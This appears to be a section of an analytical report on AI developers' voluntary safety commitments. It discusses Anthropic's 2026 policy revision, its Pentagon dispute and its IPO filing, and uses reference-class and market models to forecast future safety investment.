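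Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

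Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The 26 nuclear operators in the earlier example faced the same collective action problem.

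An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still hold back. It applies mostly to "highly capable" models, which the company defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
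| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one has weak safeguards | No specific commitment | Not stated |

The appendix leaves out the last row, which follows from the other three. That row describes a close race, where a commitment would matter most because a company is most tempted to hurry. The other rows require evidence that is hard to get, since developers keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic accepts that it will often have to rely on its own judgement.

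There are reasonable arguments both for and against one company pausing alone. If rivals are only weeks behind, the pause delays dangerous models by only those weeks, and the company could lose a great deal. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses, and each is right that the others would have carried on.

The revision also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important details. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*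 (2026), in force from July, keeps the same structure.

Anthropic kept the controls with a modest cost (C in the expression for V), such as filters that stop its models from helping to make chemical or biological weapons, and gave up the one whose cost could have been enormous. This is what we would expect if commercial pressure limits what a company will do voluntarily, though Anthropic's own argument also supports this choice.

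Anthropic's rivals had already made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. Anthropic's change stands out mainly because its earlier promise was stricter.

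### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, because it had refused to drop a control on military use. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, since that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech.

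A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)), and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If Anthropic is right, the case could discourage other developers from restricting what governments do with their models.

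None of the earlier cases involved a loss like this, and in some of them regulators rewarded early adopters. Here, the government was also a customer, and it wanted the product without the control. For a company that sells to governments, C can include lost contracts and official retaliation as well as the price of the control.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Such filings must list the risks to the company's business, and Anthropic's list takes up about 90 of roughly 300 pages. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity and that its own safeguards "are incomplete", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

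Several of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing come from its safety positions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic says it will keep speaking out on AI policy anyway. It also warns that the Pentagon dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends. Customers, it says, may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

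These warnings show what the company's lawyers thought could happen, not that it has happened. Companies have reason to list too many risks, because they can be sued if a risk they left out comes true and they lose little by listing extra ones. For the same reason, the filing probably leaves out some of the benefits that Anthropic expects from its reputation for safety.

Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Like the retailer in the Gordon-Loeb example, even a company worth $1.5 trillion would bear only part of a loss much larger than its value.

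### Sales over the same period

Anthropic's revenue grew very fast during the dispute. It totaled $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Revenue was therefore about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

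| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $4.8 billion | Safety policy rewritten; president tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's models |
| April to June | About $11.6 billion | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | Models return on 1 July; courts rule for and then against the company |

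The export controls are described in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Investors were not put off either. In Anthropic's IPO, they bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion worth (Anthropic (2026)). Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February. The shares opened 34% above the IPO price.

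The dispute clearly did not ruin Anthropic, but it may still have cost the company a great deal. Sales growth of 45% between the second and third quarters does not rule this out, because losing a tenth of sales in both quarters would have left the growth rate unchanged. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have sold without the dispute.

The record cannot show that safety helped, either. Anthropic dropped its strictest safety promise and stood by its restrictions on military use in the same month, so either decision could be credited for the growth. The growth may also have had nothing to do with safety, since demand for AI was rising quickly across the industry and Anthropic's models were useful for writing software. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth of the third quarter to ordinary commercial causes too, including unpopular versions of some models and a strong new model from OpenAI.

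The methods that helped in earlier sections do not work well here. Frontier developers are too few and too different from one another for a matched comparison. An event study of the February decisions is impossible because Anthropic's shares did not trade until 19 November 2026.

There is also little direct evidence that buyers choose an AI supplier for its safety. Buyers can notice a leak of their data or a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they cannot easily tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and the harm would mostly fall on other people. ISO 42001, a management system standard for AI, has existed since 2023, so customers could ask for a certificate. A survey of certified firms, like the one for Cyber Essentials, would show how often they do.

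### Who decides when safety costs money

Anthropic's owners have unusually little control over it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

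Anthropic's structure lets its leaders spend more on safety than investors would choose, but does not require them to. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust. In the earlier cases, managers with similar freedom from investors adopted climate pledges that investors disliked and may have blocked clawback clauses that investors wanted.

In an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, Cornell University professor Sarah Kreps said the real test will come when providing a public benefit becomes costly. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would relax their models' restrictions as they face more competition, including from Chinese models that answer almost anything.

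### Proposals for agreed limits

Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow the development of more capable models only if the whole industry does.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower one.

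Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models without changing its score.

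A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict one route to more capable AI and leave another open, much as the American car-safety rule let carmakers fit automatic belts instead of airbags. A broader set of tests would be harder to avoid but also harder to agree on, because each company would prefer the tests on which its models look furthest from the limit.

An agreement would also need a way to detect and penalize companies that break it, because otherwise cheating can be profitable, as it is for the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the checking, but they don't yet have that role at every developer that would have to join. Neither the evaluators nor the companies can impose a penalty like the plant shutdowns that the nuclear regulator can order.

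## Forecasting voluntary AI safety investment from this record

Laws now impose a few duties on frontier AI developers, but most of their safety spending is still voluntary. Firms in other industries have faced similar choices for decades, and forecasters can start from their record. A useful forecast must be about something outsiders can later check, such as the share of staff or computing devoted to safety, whether third parties test a model before its release, or whether a company keeps a published commitment.

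### What outsiders can measure

Developers are not required to show safety spending in their accounts, so forecasters have to use substitutes. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated roughly that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Forecasters can also track job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI through the daily archive in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but postings measure hiring rather than current staff. For example, a company with 5,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, might advertise 500 jobs, 50 of them in safety. Safety would make up 10% of its postings, but filling every job would raise safety's share of staff only from 2% to 2.7%.

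Research output has a similar problem. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to judge from each publication's title whether it concerns safety. The Google DeepMind data come from an index of papers, while the OpenAI and Anthropic data come from posts on their websites, so comparing the companies is risky. Changes within one company over time are more informative.

Safety's share of a firm's computing spending can fall while the dollar amount rises. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If safety's share fell from 4% to 2% over a year of such growth, spending on safety would still double. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they are predicting the share or the dollar amount.

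### Starting from how often it happened before

Reference-class forecasting starts from how often something happened in similar cases, then adjusts for what is special about this one. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team that was writing a school textbook in the 1970s and expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how similar teams had done and learned that about 40% had never finished, while the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman calls so close a match a fluke, but the comparison did show that the team's own estimate was far too low.

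Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to use several classes and to think harder if they give different forecasts.

The closest reference class for AI safety promises is other AI safety promises. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, and the list later grew to 20. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), so the base rate for keeping that promise is 60%. With only 20 companies, chance could easily move this figure by 10 or 20 points.

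Writing a framework takes little effort, but developers have found demanding promises harder to keep. The OpenAI team that was promised a fifth of the company's computing power lasted ten months, and Anthropic's promise never to proceed without adequate safeguards lasted about two and a half years. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* recounts that Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the pledge in 2025. These cases can't give a failure rate, because only broken promises make news. But they suggest that a forecaster should start well below 60% when estimating the chance that a company will keep a promise that could make it give up a product or a lead.

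Earlier industries provide a wider class: the share of firms that had a control without having to.

| Control | Share of firms that had it | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials certificate, UK, 2024 | 0.6% | The firm and its customers |
| Worker safety certificate, listed US manufacturers, 1999–2011 | 4% | Workers, and firms whose customers ask for it |
| Climate pledge, listed US companies, 2005–2023 | 8% | People outside the firm |
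| Clawback clause, large group of listed US companies, 2013 | 45% | Shareholders and lenders |
| Board risk committee, listed US banks below the legal threshold, 2018 | 54% | Shareholders and lenders |
| Audit, small UK companies in the first year it was optional | 67% | Lenders and owners |

Controls that protect the people who finance a firm were common, and other controls were rare. The certificate figures understate how many firms had the underlying controls, since many Cyber Essentials holders said they would have had them even without the certificate. Some of the other high figures are partly due to the law, because companies expected a clawback mandate and the British companies had bought compulsory audits the year before.

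Forecasts for frontier developers should start above the low figures, because these developers are large and prominent, and such companies joined voluntary programmes more often. But the table gives no reason to expect a high adoption rate for controls that mainly protect outsiders.

### When early controls paid

Four conditions recur in the cases where adopting early paid off.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | State for AI developers in late 2026 |
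|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the control | Members of the carbon exchange, whose emissions auditors checked, gained when the House passed the carbon bill | Partly met: evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody audits safety budgets |
| Buyers or lenders ask for it | UK suppliers needed Cyber Essentials for contracts, and US banks charged less after companies adopted clawbacks | Partly met for data security; little sign of it for catastrophic risk, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions |
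| A mandate of the same kind is likely | Exchange members had practised the trading that the bill would have required, but GM's airbags earned nothing under a rule that also allowed automatic belts | Met for safety frameworks, which European and Californian rules now cover; uncertain for outside testing before release |
| The losses fall on the firm | Responsible Care may have prevented accidents at members' own plants but did not cut their pollution | Met for leaks and faulty products; mostly unmet for a catastrophe |

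A firm's decision to adopt a control that meets all four conditions, such as protecting business customers' data, needs no special explanation. Pausing work on a dangerous model while rivals continue meets almost none of the conditions.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a study in which developers did best on earlier promises about marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. By the last condition, companies should have done well on security, because a stolen model hurts its developer. But outsiders can see a watermark, while companies have good reason to hide how they protect their weights, so the study may have measured what companies disclosed as much as what they did.

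Expected rules can also change behaviour before they take effect. The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* reports that the Clean Power Plan, a federal climate rule proposed after the carbon bill failed, led companies to disclose more about their emissions.

### How likely must a mandate be?

The carbon vote allows a rough estimate of how much a likely mandate can be worth to early adopters. Members of the carbon exchange gained 0.82% when the House passed the bill. If the vote raised the chance of a law by 30 percentage points, A, the early adopter's advantage if a law were certain, was 0.82%/0.30, or about 2.7% of a member's value.

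Now take a control whose adoption cuts the firm's value by 1.0%, as joining Climate Leaders did, at a time when investors put the chance of a mandate at p₀. The 1.0% already includes whatever credit investors give for that chance. If the chance later rises to p, the value of having adopted is

V = −1.0% + (p − p₀) × A

V reaches zero when p = p₀ + 1.0/2.7, or about 37 percentage points above p₀. If investors' p began at 20%, the firm breaks even once it reaches 57%.

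The 30-point rise is an assumption. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) reports prices from Intrade, a betting market where people traded on whether a carbon law would pass by the end of 2010. The odds peaked at 57% when the House passed the bill. But a chart in *The Course of Climate Legislation, in Graphs* (Smith, 2009) shows that they had been climbing for weeks, so the vote itself may have added less than 30 points.

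| Assumed rise in the chance of a law | A | Extra chance needed to break even | Highest p₀ at which breaking even is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8.2% | 12 points | 88% |
| 20 points | 4.1% | 24 points | 76% |
| 30 points | 2.7% | 37 points | 63% |
| 40 points | 2.1% | 49 points | 51% |
| 57 points (odds were zero before the vote) | 1.4% | 70 points | 30% |

The last column is there because a probability can't exceed 100%. If investors already think a law is 80% likely, that probability can rise by at most 20 points, so a firm that pays 1.0% can recover the money from the rise only if A is at least 5%.

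These figures are illustrative. The 0.82% is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, which alone could move the break-even distance in the middle row from 25 to 68 points. The example also combines the cost of one programme with the benefit of another. Climate Leaders companies gained only 0.41% from the vote, which would make their A about 1.4% and their break-even distance 73 points. That gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so their A may have been zero, in which case no increase in the odds would have repaid them. Any control that differs from the eventual rule can also have an A of zero.

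Langer and Lemoine, in *What Were the Odds?*, use option prices as well as share prices to better estimate what investors expected. They estimate that investors gave the outcome of the 2016 US election a 12% chance beforehand. The betting market that Meng (2016) examines in *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost* is a weaker guide because it was small, with only 143 traders exchanging about $190,000 in total.

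Meng's own result shows how much the wording of a law can matter. The bill would have given free emission permits to manufacturers in industries that spent more than 5% of their sales on energy and traded heavily with other countries. Meng compared companies just above and just below the 5% line and estimated that, if the bill had been certain to pass, those above it would have been worth 7 to 9 percentage points more. That is about three times the estimated benefit of joining the exchange. No company could have earned the permits by preparing, because the rule used each industry's energy costs from 2004 to 2006.

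The odds can also fall sharply after a firm has paid. Farber (2009), in *Cap-and-Trade*, found they were still 50% a month after the vote, but by February 2010 they were 16.9%, according to Grist's *What are chances of cap and trade bill becoming law this year* (2010). With A at 2.7%, the 40-point fall from the peak would reduce an exchange member's value by 1.1%, more than the vote had added.

Nobody knows A for an AI control, but the control's cost still strongly affects whether it pays off. If A were 2.7% and investors began by ignoring the chance of a law, a control costing 0.01% of a company's value would break even at a less than 0.5% chance of a law. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that control would cost $150 million, enough to pay for a lot of outside testing. Under the same assumptions, a pause costing 5% of the company's value, or $75 billion, would not pay off even if a law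 were certain. Forecasters should therefore give cheap controls a much higher chance of adoption than expensive ones, which matches what developers have done so far.

### Where the comparison fails

Wildeford notes that the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people, led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but that a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to write such a law. The absence of such a disaster from the record is therefore weak evidence about how likely one is. A disaster on that scale would also harm AI developers' own managers and shareholders, which gives them a reason for care that few polluters had. That reason is weak if they expect rivals to run the same risk anyway.

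There are also so few frontier developers that one company's change of policy can shift the industry's rate considerably. With five developers, it moves the rate by 20 percentage points. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks developers on safety, reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh place and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Forecasting the industry therefore means forecasting what particular companies and the people who run them will do.

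AI also changes faster than most technologies that firms have had to make safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that this makes nuclear power a poor guide. It suggests learning from finance about speed, cybersecurity about hostile users, company-wide risk management about breadth, and environmental protection about harm to outsiders. Using several reference classes follows Kahneman's advice, and these classes give different results. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer breaches, while voluntary environmental programmes often achieved little for outsiders. For catastrophic misuse of AI, a forecaster should give the environmental record more weight, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

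Finally, some founders want more than profit. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing business. But the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic among four developers that once banned military uses and now seek defence partnerships, so its refusal protected the limits that remained.

Anthropic's finances are also mixed evidence about its future safety spending. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, which gives it room to spend on safety, but also about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing, which it can meet only if sales keep growing. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If so, the company's actions may surprise investors who relied on the filing.

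Measuring voluntary effort will also get harder as laws accumulate. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) find it difficult to separate the emission cuts companies chose to make from those caused by a mix of taxes, subsidies and rules. The same problem arises when an AI developer tests its models in Europe because the law requires it, then uses the same tests everywhere.

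### Will markets reward safety?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors can all push developers towards safety, provided that companies disclose their risks in a standard form. Safer companies would get cheaper capital and more contracts, and rivals would copy them. They describe the value of a risky investment as

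RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) measures how much the profit could vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation.

Suppose a developer can release a model now, with an expected profit of $100 million and a σ of $50 million, or test it for longer and release it later, with an expected profit of $95 million and a σ of $20 million. For investors with a λ of 0.5, the quick release is worth $75 million and the later one $85 million. For investors with a λ of 0.1, the quick release is worth $95 million and the later one $93 million. Tomei and colleagues think λ falls during periods of hype, so the market would reward caution least when investors are most excited about AI. They also accept that E(X) normally leaves out harm to outsiders and that markets alone can't protect society.

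The examples in Tomei and colleagues' paper show that market pressure can reduce risk but doesn't always do so. Owners of commercial buildings improved their roofs after insurers raised premiums. BP lost $105 billion of its market value after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but the prospect of such a loss had not prevented the spill. The paper also cites the US military, with a budget of $916 billion, as a buyer whose standards shape its suppliers. In 2026 the military used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic.

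Others expect competition to weaken safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a developer by spending less on safety, and that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a reason to follow. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and then Anthropic loosened their policies in that order, which fits this argument, although the three companies may have reached the same conclusion separately.

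Wildeford sees this danger but also describes how voluntary controls could gain force without a new law. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with industry practice. If most developers test their models before release, one that skips the tests may have to pay for the resulting harm. Early adopters would then make carelessness more expensive for other developers. But this could also make developers reluctant to start a practice that courts might later hold them to.

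The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different harms. Markets can reward a developer for preventing leaks and unreliable answers, because customers notice these failures and will pay to avoid them. The record from other industries gives little reason to expect markets to reward preventing harm to third parties. Better disclosure may not change that, since investors marked down emissions targets more when an auditor had checked the company's figures.

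Insurance could in principle lead a developer to budget for third parties' losses, but only up to the amount insurers will cover. Anthropic warned in its filing that this amount may be too little for a catastrophe.

### What should change a forecast

An action is stronger evidence that a company would accept a serious loss for safety when companies that would not are much less likely to take it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer would accept such a loss. If 90% of companies that would accept the loss would publish a new safety policy in a given year, and 70% of other companies would too, a new policy raises the estimate only to 24%. If 30% of companies that would accept the loss would delay a major release in a given year while a rival was close behind, and only 2% of other companies would, one such delay raises the estimate to 79%.

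Several other events should raise a forecast:

- Large customers start to require outside test results in their contracts, or insurers charge less to developers that have them.
- A bill that would require testing before release comes close to passing. Anthropic's shares now trade, so researchers could use Langer and Lemoine's method to estimate what investors expect the law to cost the company.
- Safety's share of job postings rises for a year or more at both Anthropic and OpenAI.
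- An evaluator publishes serious criticism and keeps its access. Approval from an evaluator that a developer could replace is much weaker evidence.

Other events should lower the forecast. It would be a clear sign of erosion if OpenAI used the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival, or if developers redacted more of the evaluators' reports or ended the arrangements early. A court ruling or new law that cancelled the existing duties would remove part of the reason to prepare, as the failure of the carbon bill did for members of the exchange. A fall in AI sales should also lower the forecast, because developers with large computing bills would have to cut something, and that might be safety. American factories under pressure from imports let injuries rise.
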